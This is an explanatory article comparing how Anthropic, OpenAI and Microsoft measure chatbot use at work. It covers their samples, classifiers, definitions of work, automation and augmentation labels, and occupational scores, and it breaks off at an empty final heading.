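# The Anthropic Economic Index compared with OpenAI and Microsoft studies of chatbot use at work

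## What did the three studies examine, and what did each count as work?

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model and chatbot. The first report appeared in February 2025 and the latest in June 2026. For each report, Anthropic takes a large sample of conversations, uses Claude to label them by the kind of work they resemble, and publishes the totals. Two other developers have studied their own chatbots in much the same way. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by a team from OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, classified messages to OpenAI's chatbot. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Microsoft, classified conversations with Bing Copilot, a chatbot tied to the company's search engine. The Microsoft team posted its paper in July 2025 and has revised it several times, most recently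 in October 2026.

Earlier research on AI and jobs relied heavily on prediction. Eloundou and colleagues, for example, had annotators judge the share of an occupation's tasks on which a language model would save at least half the time. Such judgments describe what the technology could do, which may differ from how people use it. Surveys come closer to actual use, but they depend on what respondents remember and choose to report. Chatterji and colleagues see reasons to expect bias in these answers and note that no survey had tracked the content of conversations. Conversation logs preserve exactly what people typed, but they rarely show who those people were or whether an employer was paying for their time. The three teams dealt with this gap in different ways.

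### O*NET

All three projects describe work using O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. O*NET lists more than 18,000 tasks, each belonging to one occupation. Software developers' tasks, for instance, include modifying existing software to correct errors, analysing what users need, coordinating the installation of new systems and writing project status reports.

The tasks fall under three levels of work activities, which many occupations can share. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later Microsoft study of the company's workplace chatbot, lists these levels from narrow to broad as detailed, intermediate and generalized. A developer's coding duties come under intermediate activities such as programming computer systems, which people in other technical jobs also perform. These duties also come under the generalized activity of working with computers.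 There are 332 intermediate activities and 41 generalized ones.

Anthropic matched conversations to tasks, while OpenAI and Microsoft matched them to the 332 intermediate work activities. Researchers can link a task directly to an occupation, but they must link an activity to every occupation that performs it, so they need a further calculation before they can use activities to rank occupations.

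### Samples and classifiers

Chatterji and colleagues randomly selected messages that people sent on ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans between May 2024 and June 2025, excluding business accounts. The study covers 1.5 million conversations, according to *How people are using ChatGPT*, OpenAI's announcement of the paper. It labels each message separately because some people use one long conversation for many topics, and a single label for all of it would mean little. Since a message on its own is often too short to interpret, the model that assigns the labels also reads up to ten earlier messages as context. That model was GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, according to cipherself (2025), in *openai-classifier-prompts*, a public copy of the study's instructions to the model.

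Anthropic labels whole conversations. For its January 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) analysed one million conversations from users worldwide on the Free, Pro and Max plans of Claude.ai, dated 13 to 20 November 2025. It also analysed one million records from its first-party API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Each API record is one request and one response, because the data doesn't link requests to earlier ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned each conversation or API record to one O*NET task. The previous report used Sonnet 4, and Anthropic has found that changing the model shifts the labels modestly, so a difference of a point or two between reports may be partly due to the change of model.

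For its June 2026 report, Anthropic replaced weekly samples with continuous daily ones and added sessions in Cowork, its product for longer tasks. Requests about tax were eight times as common on 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, as on the average day in May, so a weekly sample from mid-April would have overstated how often people usually use AI for tax preparation.

Microsoft's data are the oldest. Tomlinson and colleagues used about 200,000 conversations that people in the United States held with Bing Copilot from January to September 2024, and they acknowledge that models have improved dramatically since then. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, first summarizes what the user wants to achieve and what the chatbot does, each in the style of an O*NET activity and with four rewordings. The researchers then sort the 332 activities by their similarity to these summaries,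 and GPT-4o classifies each activity separately as a match or not. A conversation can therefore match several activities or none. When Counts, Chen and colleagues applied the procedure to workplace conversations from early 2026, they found an average of 1.68 activities per conversation on the user's side and 3.26 on the chatbot's.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic (January 2026 report) | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
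| Product | ChatGPT | Claude.ai and first-party API | Bing Copilot |
| Country | Worldwide | Worldwide | United States |
| Period | May 2024 to June 2025 | 13 to 20 November 2025 | January to September 2024 |
| Sample | 1.5 million conversations | 1 million conversations and 1 million API records | About 200,000 conversations |
| Outside the sample | Business accounts | Claude.ai plans other than Free, Pro and Max | Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace product |
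| Unit | One message, with earlier ones as context | Whole conversation, or one API request and response | Whole conversation |
| O*NET match | One of 332 activities, or none | One task | Any number of 332 activities |
| Classifier | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
| Test for work | Does the message seem related to employment? | Is the purpose work, coursework or personal? | No test of purpose |

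To check how reliable these labels are, three of the Microsoft authors labelled 195 conversations by hand and kept 100 of them for a final test. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. On the user's goal, pairs of humans scored between 0.41 and 0.58, and GPT-4o scored between 0.35 and 0.44 against the same people. Tomlinson and colleagues note that two human annotators in the OpenAI study reached only 0.27 on a similar task. Much of the difficulty comes from O*NET itself, because reasonable people can often disagree about whether an activity describes a conversation. Random mistakes largely cancel out in the study's full sample, but a consistent bias towards certain activities would not, and agreement scores this low do not rule out such a bias.

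### Three meanings of work

OpenAI judges each message by its apparent purpose. Chatterji and colleagues describe the label as showing whether a message is "used for paid work", but the instruction they gave the model, which OpenAI has published, is looser. It is to judge whether the last message seems "likely to be related to doing some work/employment". In the instruction's two examples, a request to rewrite an HR complaint counts as work, and a question about whether ice reduces pimples does not. The model answers 1 or 0, with no separate category for school. It receives no information about the user's job or education, so it cannot distinguish an accountant's quick factual question at the office from the same question asked by anyone else.

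Palazzolo and Holmes reported in *The Secrets OpenAI Revealed About ChatGPT* that, by this test, non-work messages rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. Work messages still grew about 3.4-fold over the year, while non-work messages grew eightfold. Newcomers with more personal interests account for part of the shift, but most of the growth in non-work use came from people who already had accounts and broadened what they asked about.

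OpenAI has continued the series since February 2026 under the name Signals, with the same instructions and a sample of 100,000 consumer messages a month. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) described the first release as showing a steady decline in the amount of work-related messaging between July 2024 and December 2025. However, the public files contain only shares and rankings, so they show that the proportion of work messages fell but not whether the number did. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reported that the balance of work and non-work use "continued in line with past trends" during the first quarter. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated on 26 October, extends the monthly series to September 2026. Neither text gives a newer percentage for work than the "approximately 30%" in the September 2025 announcement. Signals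 leaves out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If people move their professional tasks to those products, the work share on consumer plans will fall even if total work use grows.

In Anthropic's early reports, Claude matched conversations to occupational tasks but did not record whether the person was at work, at school or at home. In January 2026 Anthropic added a label that separates the three. Of the Claude.ai conversations from November 2025, 46% were work, 19% coursework and 35% personal; in the API sample, 74% were work. The label gives some idea of how many non-work conversations the task matching had included. In one large group of conversations about fixing and developing software, Claude classified only 64% as work, even though these tasks closely match a recognized occupation.

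Anthropic checked this label and the others it introduced at the same time against a human researcher's reading of a small set of transcripts. It considers the labels reliable for direction but not for exact values. In the June 2026 report, Anthropic found that personal use rose from around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, as one would expect if the label measures purpose.

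Anthropic's 46% and OpenAI's 27% are a weak basis for concluding that Claude is used more for work than ChatGPT, though it may be. OpenAI's figure is for June 2025 and Anthropic's is for November. Anthropic counts each conversation once, whatever its length, whereas OpenAI samples messages at random, which gives long conversations more chances to appear. Anthropic's classifier also has coursework as a third category, while OpenAI's must label a student's essay as either work or non-work.

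The Microsoft study does not consider whether a conversation was for work or personal purposes. Tomlinson and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to find direct evidence that the user is trying to carry out an activity as O*NET defines it. Someone who asks for technical support is counted as resolving a technical problem, not as providing support to others. Pay makes no difference, so a person planning a family holiday can match an activity that travel agents perform for a living, and the conversation then counts towards the relevance of AI to travel agents. Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge that O*NET is US-centric, may lag behind current practice and omits valuable work outside occupations, such as running a household or volunteering. Their results therefore describe activities that resemble paid work, and the paper has no equivalent of the 27% or the 46%.

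### One request under three definitions

Suppose a student pastes an error message from a programming assignment into a chatbot and asks it to fix the code.

In OpenAI's study, the label depends on what else the model can see. If an earlier message mentions the assignment, the sensible label is non-work. If the student pastes only the error, the message looks like one a professional might send, and the model may well label it as work. A separate OpenAI classifier matches the message to an O*NET work activity in either case, so a message labeled non-work can still be assigned a work activity. That classifier's instructions, as cipherself reproduces them, include a request to fix a bug as a worked example and give an activity under "working with computers" as the correct answer.

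Anthropic uses Claude to assign the conversation to one task. Claude may choose the developer's task of modifying software to correct errors, which was the most common task on Claude.ai in November 2025. Or it may treat the exchange as tutoring and choose a teacher's task; help with coursework makes up most of what Anthropic records under education and library occupations. Before 2026, the homework would have counted toward the total for one of those occupations. Since then, a second label should mark it as coursework, so researchers can exclude it.

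Microsoft's procedure would probably match the student's goal to resolving computer problems or programming computer systems. It would probably match the chatbot's part to one of those activities, to explaining technical details, or to both. All the matches count. The first-stage instruction includes a field where GPT-4o judges whether the user is a student doing homework, but Tomlinson and colleagues call this field an unused remnant of early testing. The student's bug therefore raises the measured relevance of AI to programmers just as a programmer's bug would.

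### Public data

Outside researchers can download totals from all three companies, but not the conversations behind them. Anthropic posts its data and its full instructions to Claude on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. The January 2026 release covers both consumer and business use and breaks Claude.ai use down by country and region. Tomlinson and colleagues have posted their scores for each occupation on the code-sharing site GitHub, along with the measures of use and success they calculate them from. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics now uses the scores in its categories of AI exposure.

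Of the three, OpenAI releases data most regularly. The first version contained 16 files, including the monthly work share, the work share on each subscription plan, and the share of US messages in each of the more common intermediate work activities, for all messages and for work messages alone. OpenAI groups the rare activities under "other". OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) announced country-by-country figures in August, and Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) offer version 3.0 in *Download data and methodology* under a licence that lets anyone reuse the data with attribution. OpenAI (2026) leaves out people who said they were under 18 or who opted out of having their conversations used for training. It also adds a little random noise to every count so that nobody can work back from the totals to a single message. The noise hardly affects the worldwide shares, but it matters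 more for fine breakdowns such as the topics of messages in a single US state. OpenAI warns that these figures also vary more because they rest on fewer messages.

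## When does each study say that AI does the work rather than helps with it?

Only Anthropic sorts conversations into automation and augmentation. OpenAI classifies messages by the kind of response the user wants, and Microsoft labels the user's work and the chatbot's work separately. OpenAI's "Doing" and "Asking" categories are not equivalent to automation and augmentation. The schemes measure different things, so the same request can look like delegation in one study and assistance in another.

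### The three schemes

Anthropic's classifier assigns each conversation to one of five patterns, which Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, define by how the user and Claude share the effort. Two of the patterns count as automation:

- Directive: the user gives Claude a task, and Claude completes it with minimal back-and-forth.
- Feedback loop: Claude does the task, and the user supplies feedback as needed.

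The other three count as augmentation:

- Task iteration: the user and Claude work on the task together over several turns.
- Learning: the user asks for information or an explanation.
- Validation: the user asks for feedback on their own work.

Feedback loops and task iteration are hard to tell apart because both involve several turns on one piece of work. The classifier counts the whole conversation as automation if the user is correcting Claude's work, and as augmentation if the user is sharing in it.

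OpenAI's classifier labels each message Asking, Doing or Expressing. Asking means seeking information or clarification to inform a decision, according to the paper's definition as quoted by National Review. OpenAI describes Doing as using the model to generate outputs or complete practical work, such as drafting text, planning or programming. Expressing covers messages that do neither, usually personal reflection, exploration or play. Between May 2024 and June 2025, 49% of messages were Asking, 40% Doing and 11% Expressing. Among work messages, Doing was the most common label, at 56%, according to the United Nations University's summary of the study, *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*.

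The Microsoft study by Tomlinson and colleagues gives every conversation two sets of labels: the user goal, which is the work the person wants help with, and the AI action, which is the work the chatbot performs. GPT-4o labels the two sides in separate prompts. For each activity it matches to a conversation, it also rates how much of that activity the chatbot could assist with or perform, on a six-level scale from "none" to "complete". Conversations from January to September 2024 had an average of about three activities on the user's side and six on the chatbot's. In 40% of conversations, the two sides had no activity in common.

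The 40% partly reflects how the researchers wrote their instructions. Answering a request for technical support counts as providing it, but asking does not, so such conversations will tend to have different labels for the user and the AI. Classification errors can add to the gap, since a mistake on either side may remove a match that a human reader would have seen. Tomlinson and colleagues also report that in 96% of conversations the activities unique to one side outnumber the shared ones. That figure adds little, because with three user goals and six AI actions, even a perfect overlap would leave as many unshared activities as shared ones.

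### Two requests under each scheme

Anthropic counts feedback loops as automation, and gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot to edit an email and then to make it more casual. Microsoft's researchers use two labels, one for what the user is trying to do and one for what the chatbot does. In an example they have used, a user asks how to print a document. The user is trying to operate office equipment, and the chatbot is training someone to use it.

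The table shows how each scheme would label both requests. Labels marked "inferred" follow from the published definitions, but the company has not applied them to the request.

| | "Edit this email", then "make it more casual" | How do I print a document? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Feedback loop: automation | Learning: augmentation (inferred) |
| OpenAI | Doing, for both messages (inferred) | Asking (inferred) |
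| Microsoft, user goal | Editing written material (inferred) | Operating office equipment |
| Microsoft, AI action | Editing written material (inferred) | Training others to use equipment |

In Microsoft's instructions, the example closest to the email is a request to spellcheck a research paper. Tomlinson and colleagues told GPT-4o that a chatbot correcting a few misspelled words is not writing a research paper, even though that may be the user's overall goal. By the same reasoning, both sides of the email conversation would match editing, and only the user's side might also match the purpose of the email, such as answering a customer.

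The printing request is typical of a wider pattern in the Copilot data, in which people bring Copilot physical jobs that it cannot do and it explains how to do them. An earlier version of the Microsoft paper lists the activities that differ most in frequency between user goals and AI actions. Operating office equipment was 11 times as common among user goals as among AI actions, and preparing food or drinks was 15 times as common. Training others to use equipment was 16 times as common among AI actions as among user goals.

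### Why the labels do not show who did the work

OpenAI's and Anthropic's labels appear to agree on these two requests, but they can easily differ on others. Someone who spends an hour on a report with a chatbot, rewriting paragraphs and sending them back for another pass, sends many messages that OpenAI labels Doing. Anthropic would probably label the whole conversation task iteration, which it counts as augmentation. The Doing label identifies a request for output, but doesn't show how much of the work the user kept. Doing messages also include requests unrelated to a job, and by OpenAI's figures only about a third were for work.

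Whether editing counts as automation depends on the definition. About two thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT are for changes to text the user supplied, and UNU reads this as augmenting human creativity rather than replacing it. Anthropic's email example is also a request to edit the user's text, but Anthropic counts it as automation. Both readings are defensible. The chatbot did the editing, but the user may have written the whole first draft, in which case the chatbot helped with the email.

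Users can also hand over work by Asking. If a manager pastes in three suppliers' quotes and asks which will cost least over five years, the request looks like Asking, because the answer informs a decision. But the chatbot has also done a comparison that an analyst might otherwise have done. Chatterji and colleagues argue that ChatGPT provides economic value through decision support, especially in knowledge-intensive jobs. Their argument is about the answer's value to the person who asked, and it leaves open whether anyone else would have been paid to find it.

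An AI action in Microsoft's sense doesn't necessarily replace the user's own work. Someone who asks Copilot how to print a document still has to print it, and without Copilot might have searched the web, asked a colleague or given up. Tomlinson and colleagues found that Copilot could help with a broader share of most activities than it could perform directly. Users also gave less positive feedback when Copilot offered support or product advice itself than when it helped them support or advise others.

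The AI's output and the user's effort can increase together, so a single label for a conversation cannot capture both. In Anthropic's data from spring 2026, work conversations that matched tasks from the best-paid third of occupations had 1.34 times as much output from Claude per turn as those from the lowest-paid third, and 1.53 times as many turns.

### How Claude's split has changed

Anthropic has used the same five patterns since its first report, so its series is the only one of the three that tracks automation over time. These are the shares for Claude.ai:

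| Data from | Report | Automation | Augmentation | Directive conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | February 2025 | 41% | 56% | 27% |
| August 2025 | September 2025 | 49% | 47% | 39% |
| November 2025 | January 2026 | 45% | 52% | 32% |

The September 2025 report was the first in which automation exceeded augmentation. The report suggests that directive use may have jumped because Claude became better at producing what people wanted on the first attempt, or because people grew more confident about handing over whole tasks. The increase appeared across a wide range of occupational categories, so a change in the mix of tasks did not explain it.

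Three months later, augmentation was ahead of automation again. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) found that the change was again broad and came mainly from task iteration rather than learning. They suggested that new features, including file creation and memory that persists between conversations, may have encouraged people to stay involved. Because automation was still higher than in January 2025, they judged that its underlying trend was upward, but that the August figure had overstated the pace.

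The evidence for that trend is weak. When Anthropic reclassified the August conversations with Sonnet 3.7, an older Claude model, the automation share was 45% rather than the 49% that Sonnet 4 gave. At 45%, the rise since January would be half as large, and augmentation would probably have stayed ahead throughout. The fall from 49% to 45% in November is no larger than the difference between the two models, and Anthropic had changed the classifier again by then. Directive use changed more, and its rise was still significant with Sonnet 3.7, so how people used Claude probably did change during 2025, but it is much less certain that automation ever overtook augmentation.

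Anthropic reported in March 2026 that augmentation on Claude.ai had risen slightly again in February, with small increases in validation and learning. It also found that users who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely than newer users to iterate with Claude, and much less likely to give it directive tasks. These long-standing users are a selected group, because early adopters differ from later ones and people who disliked Claude have left. The comparison therefore cannot show how any one person's habits change, but it does not support the idea that people delegate more as they gain experience and confidence.

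In the August 2025 data, people in countries with high Claude use relative to population tended to work with Claude on tasks (augmentation), while people in countries with low use more often delegated complete tasks to it. This difference remained after Appel, McCrory and colleagues adjusted for the kinds of tasks people brought.

### The product affects the split

In August 2025, 77% of businesses' use of Claude through the first-party API was automation, compared with about half of use on Claude.ai. Appel and colleagues attribute this to the API being programmatic, meaning that a company's software sends the request and often no person is there to discuss the answer. Anthropic's sampling probably contributes as well, since a single API record can show little back-and-forth.

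By February 2026 the automation share in the API data had fallen sharply. Over the same period, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, grew to account for a large share of the API sample. Claude Code splits a coding job into many smaller API calls, and Anthropic labels each call as a separate task. A step in the middle of a long job may look like iteration even when the person who started the job has left the agent to work alone. The fall therefore doesn't show that businesses had started to supervise Claude more closely. Anthropic describes coding as moving from augmentative use on Claude.ai to more automated workflows in the API.

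For its June 2026 report, Anthropic compared products more directly. It rated how much Claude decides for itself, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"), and compared sessions that produced the same type of output. Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork for 26 of 31 output types. Across all conversations, its average rating was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code. About a third of that difference arose because people make different things with the two kinds of product, and the rest because people delegated more in Claude Code when making the same things. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt.

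Claude Code sessions also differ in the models they use: 54% ran on Opus, Anthropic's most capable model class, compared with 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. This explains only part of the gap, because Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher among sessions that ran on Sonnet, a mid-range model. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model, although people who choose a coding agent may already be more inclined to delegate.

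The automation share measures how little the user contributes, while the autonomy score measures how much judgement the user leaves to Claude, so a task can be high on one and low on the other. Anthropic gives "Translate this document" as an example of a directive request, which counts as automation. But translations are among the outputs with the lowest autonomy, because the original text largely determines the answer. Apps, games and presentations score high on autonomy because Claude has to choose among many possible designs, even if the user then spends hours revising the result with it.

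The automation share on Claude.ai can therefore fall even if delegation is rising overall. If people use Claude Code for the tasks they most want to delegate, the conversations that remain in the chat window will look more collaborative. Microsoft's workplace data have a similar gap. *AI in the Enterprise* covers the chat window of Microsoft 365 Copilot but not the requests people make within a document or inbox, such as summarizing an email thread in Outlook. Many of those probably take one step and involve no conversation.

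### From conversations to occupations

Tomlinson and colleagues warn against using their labels to predict that occupations will lose jobs or wages if AI performs their activities and gain them if AI only assists. The effect depends on business decisions that do not appear in chat logs. If AI makes software developers more productive, a firm may hire more of them because each one achieves more, or fewer because a smaller team can do the same work. They also cite the cash machine, which automated a core task of bank tellers. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of teller jobs rose.

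The October 2026 version of the Microsoft paper makes a narrower prediction about which occupations are likely to delegate tasks to AI and which are likely to use it as an assistant. The researchers calculate two AI applicability scores for each occupation, one from user goals and one from AI actions. Each score measures how far the occupation's work overlaps with successful use of Copilot. They then use principal components, a statistical technique that separates what two measures share from where they differ, to distinguish occupations where AI is relevant in general from those that lean towards delegation or assistance. Media and financial operations lean towards delegation. Food preparation leans towards assistance, as does installation, maintenance and repair.

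Part of this result follows from how the researchers built the scores. They exclude physical tasks from the AI-action score because a text chatbot cannot do them. GPT-5 identified these tasks, and its answers matched those of two human annotators on 183 and 184 of 200 examples. The exclusion is sensible, but it shifts every occupation with a lot of physical work towards assistance, regardless of how people in that occupation use AI. The conversations also do not show the user's job, so the method predicts what cooks or financial analysts might delegate rather than measuring what they do delegate.

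### Outside checks on delegation

*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside the three companies, tested whether AI can do the work without help. The researchers matched public ChatGPT conversations to O*NET tasks, then built simulated work assignments for nine occupations that often appeared in the conversations. They gave an AI agent running on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 nearly 5,000 assignments to complete alone, and about 3,200 versions that left out key details, so that the agent had to ask a simulated user for them. They did not label the conversations as automation or augmentation.

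Working alone, the agent made about 60% of the required tool calls correctly and averaged 4.08 out of 5 for following the intended workflow. When it could consult a user, it completed more of the workflow but made more mistakes in its tool calls and more claims that the tools' results did not support. The missing details may have caused some of those mistakes. Kimi also wrote the assignments and played both the user and the tools, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people and AI work together in an office.

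*The Delegation Divide* (2026) covers far more tasks, but it relies on AI models' judgement rather than testing. The models rated 18,796 O*NET tasks on four levels according to how much of each task an AI agent could take over. They rated half of the tasks as at least partly delegable, but put only 2.4% at the top level, where the agent can finish the task without any human step. Clerical occupations had by far the largest share at that level.

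The 2.4% is consistent with the 45% of Claude.ai conversations that Anthropic classed as automation in November 2025, because Anthropic's figure counts a popular request every time someone makes it, while the ratings count each task once. A request is also usually much smaller than an O*NET task. For example, a customer service representative can leave Claude to change the tone of an email but must still find out what went wrong with the order, decide on a refund and deal with the customer's reply.

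## Do the studies agree on which tasks and occupations use AI?

The three studies agree that people use chatbots mainly for information work, such as writing, programming and looking things up, and seldom for physical work. They disagree about which kind of information work is most common, and even more about its share. Part of the disagreement reflects real differences in how people use Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot. Part also comes from fitting conversations into O*NET categories, which affects the occupational rankings most.

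### The leading task on each platform

Coding is the most common use of Claude. Anthropic found that tasks from computer and mathematical occupations made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations between 5 and 12 February 2026. That share had fallen by 18% since August 2025, as coding moved to the first-party API and Claude Code. Use of Claude.ai also became less concentrated, with the ten most common tasks falling from 24% of conversations in November 2025 to 19% in February, while management tasks rose from 3% to 5%.

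On ChatGPT, writing made up about 40% of work messages in June 2025, and programming made up only 4.2% of all messages, according to UNU. Comparing that 4.2% with Claude's 35% exaggerates the gap, because the ChatGPT figure covers a single topic and the Claude figure covers a whole family of occupations. Technical help, the ChatGPT category that includes programming, made up about 10% of work messages. The gap is still large, probably because the two products attract different users.

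Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that gathering information was the most common user goal on Copilot, making up 23.2% of goals in Microsoft's data from January to September 2024. Obtaining information about goods or services was also among the largest categories. Both are natural uses of a chatbot tied to a search engine.

Claude use looks more like ChatGPT use when Anthropic classifies conversations by what they produce. In spring 2026, about a third of chat and Cowork conversations produced written deliverables such as documents and presentations, and about a sixth produced code and technical work. Among work conversations, the most common output was documents and reports, at 20%. These figures exclude Claude Code, where much of the programming now takes place, but they suggest that people use the chat window less for coding than the occupational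 figures imply.

### How Microsoft scores an occupation

A list of common tasks does not show which occupations AI is relevant to. Tomlinson and colleagues use the AI applicability score for that. On both the user-goal side and the AI-action side, they add up the following product over all the activities in an occupation:

importance weight × usage threshold × completion rate × scope

- Importance weight is the activity's share of the occupation's work, estimated from O*NET ratings. The weights for each occupation add up to 1.
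- The usage threshold is 1 if the activity accounts for at least 0.05% of Copilot use, and 0 if it does not.
- Completion rate is how often Copilot completes the task when the activity comes up.
- Scope is how often Copilot could help with, or perform, a substantial part of the activity as a whole.

The applicability score is the average of the two sides.

The job of a hypothetical museum events assistant is 50% answering visitors' inquiries, 30% writing promotional material and 20% arranging furniture. In this example, the first two activities pass the threshold on both sides. The last three numbers in each product below are the weight, the completion rate and the scope.

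| Activity | User goals | AI actions |
|---|---|---|
| Answering inquiries | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.18 | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.14 |
| Writing promotional material | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.12 | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.06 |
| Arranging furniture | 0 (below the threshold) | 0 (physical task) |
| Total | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The events assistant's score is 0.25, the average of 0.30 and 0.20. It combines how much of the job appears in Copilot conversations with how well those conversations go. It does not mean that a quarter of events assistants use Copilot, or that Copilot could do a quarter of their work.

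If answering inquiries grew from 0.1% to 10% of Copilot use, its usage share would rise a hundredfold, but the assistant's score would stay the same as long as completion and scope did. Tomlinson and colleagues say that the threshold makes the score less sensitive to the habits of Copilot users. However, it makes the score more sensitive to small changes in rare activities, which count for nothing at 0.04% of use and in full at 0.05%. Scores rose over the nine months of data mainly because people used Copilot for a wider range of activities, and completion rates improved only a little.

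In the October 2026 version of the paper, the broad occupational groups with the highest scores are computer and mathematical, sales, and office and administrative support. Among narrower groups, media and communication workers score highest at 0.38, followed by sales representatives in services at 0.35 and information and record clerks at 0.33. Computer occupations score 0.29, and forest and conservation workers score lowest at 0.03.

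Microsoft's scores have a correlation of 0.73 with the predictions by Eloundou and colleagues when occupations are weighted by employment, which suggests that the predictions account for about half of the variation in the scores. The two measures agree less on pay. Earlier studies found that AI was much more relevant to well-paid occupations, but the correlation between Microsoft's scores and wages is only 0.13. Tomlinson and colleagues think some of this difference may arise because earlier work did not weight occupations by employment.

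Legal support workers rank oddly low, at 0.06, the same score as agricultural workers and construction helpers, although paralegals spend much of their time on documents. One possible reason is that O*NET describes their work in specifically legal terms, which few conversations with a general chatbot closely match.

### A direct comparison across 332 activities

Bick, Blandin and colleagues put the three companies' data on a common scale by calculating the share of each platform's use that falls under each of O*NET's 332 intermediate work activities. They used Microsoft's labels for user goals. David Deming, one of the four economists, also co-wrote the ChatGPT study.

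Anthropic publishes its data by task, so it had to be converted to intermediate activities. The conversion divides each task's share equally among the occupations that list it, then among the detailed activities that O*NET links to it, and adds up the pieces under each intermediate activity. For example, if a task accounts for 1% of conversations and appears under two occupations, with two detailed activities in each, each of the four links receives 0.25% of conversations. Equal division is a reasonable assumption, but it can blur differences that were clear in the original tasks.

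The table gives the correlations between the platforms' shares. The rank correlation compares only the order of the activities, from most to least common.

| | 332 activities | 332 activities, by rank | 37 categories | 9 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

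The first two columns differ so much because of a few very large activities. The average share across the 332 activities is 0.3%, but the ten largest on each platform account for between 46% and 61% of all use. Designing computer systems or applications has 16.7% of use in the Claude data and 0.5% in the ChatGPT data. An ordinary correlation depends on how far each share is from the average, so this one activity influences the result more than hundreds of small ones. It affects a rank correlation less, because 0.5% is still above average and the activity therefore ranks fairly high on ChatGPT too. Gathering information has a similar effect on the Copilot comparisons, with 23.2% of use on Copilot, 3.5% on ChatGPT and 0.7% on Claude.

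The platforms are fairly similar in which activities are common and which are rare. Some of this similarity is to be expected, because many O*NET activities involve handling objects or operating machinery, and these hardly appear in any chatbot's data.

The 0.94 correlation between OpenAI's and Anthropic's data is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because it rests on only nine points and O*NET's broad categories can hide the contrast between the two products. For instance, O*NET counts both working with computers and documenting information as work output, so a platform used heavily for code can look much like one used heavily for documents. Microsoft's data still differ when only nine categories are used, so small disagreements about labels cannot be the main reason for that difference.

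These figures come from different periods, so differences between products cannot be separated from changes over time. Bick and colleagues used OpenAI's February 2026 release, Anthropic's March 2025 release and Microsoft's data from 2024. Coding has become less dominant on Claude.ai since the Anthropic release, so Claude might look more like ChatGPT in newer data.

### Why generic activities absorb so many conversations

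Bick and colleagues argue that much of the concentration arises because the classifiers have no information about the user's occupation. O*NET often describes an activity by its purpose within a job, which the text of a conversation may not reveal. In their example, an economics professor asks a chatbot to help analyse data for a research project. O*NET would class this as researching topics in an area of expertise. A classifier given only the conversation might choose analysing data to identify trends, which O*NET does not list for economics professors.

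Editing accounts for 15.1% of use in the OpenAI data, but only 2.4% of US workers hold occupations for which O*NET lists editing written materials. Many more people edit at work, but for most occupations O*NET treats editing as part of a larger activity, such as preparing reports or drafting legal documents.

The economists also compared the chat data with their own survey of US workers, conducted in four waves from August 2025 to May 2026. Workers saw the ten most important activities in their occupation and reported which they performed and which they used AI for. Directing organizational operations had the largest share of AI use in the survey, at 4.1%, but its share was 0.2% or less in each company's data.

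A single activity accounts for half of the total squared difference between the survey and the ChatGPT data, and for more than 60% with Claude and with Copilot. A few activities are far more common in the chat data than in the survey, while many others are less common by smaller amounts. One would expect this pattern if conversations that belong under many specific activities were being counted under a few generic ones.

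But the survey has its own bias. A lawyer who uses AI to edit contracts can report this as editing only if editing is among the ten activities shown on the screen. Editing accounts for only 0.1% of AI use in the survey, which surely understates how much editing people do with AI. Earlier waves asked about basic activities instead, and writing ranked first, as it does in the ChatGPT data.

The lack of data on users' occupations also does not explain why the leading activity differs by platform, since none of the three classifiers receives that information. Editing is 15.1% of use on ChatGPT, 3.7% on Claude and 1.6% on Copilot. Some of this difference may arise because OpenAI counts messages, so five revisions of one letter can add five messages to editing. But people probably do edit more with ChatGPT and write more code with Claude.

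The error matters more when researchers use activities to infer occupations. If a lawyer's request is classified as editing, a calculation based on O*NET will assign it to editors and other occupations for which O*NET lists editing, not to lawyers. Bick and colleagues conclude that occupational shares calculated this way are likely to be inaccurate.

Microsoft's threshold limits the effect of inflated shares somewhat, because a larger share cannot raise the score once an activity has passed 0.05%. It does not help activities whose conversations are assigned to generic ones instead. Directing organizational operations appears in occupations that employ 43% of US workers, but its share of Copilot user goals rounds to 0.0%. That is below the threshold, so the activity would add nothing to the user-goal side of any occupation's score. This may help explain why top executives score only 0.11.

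### What changes when the user's occupation is known

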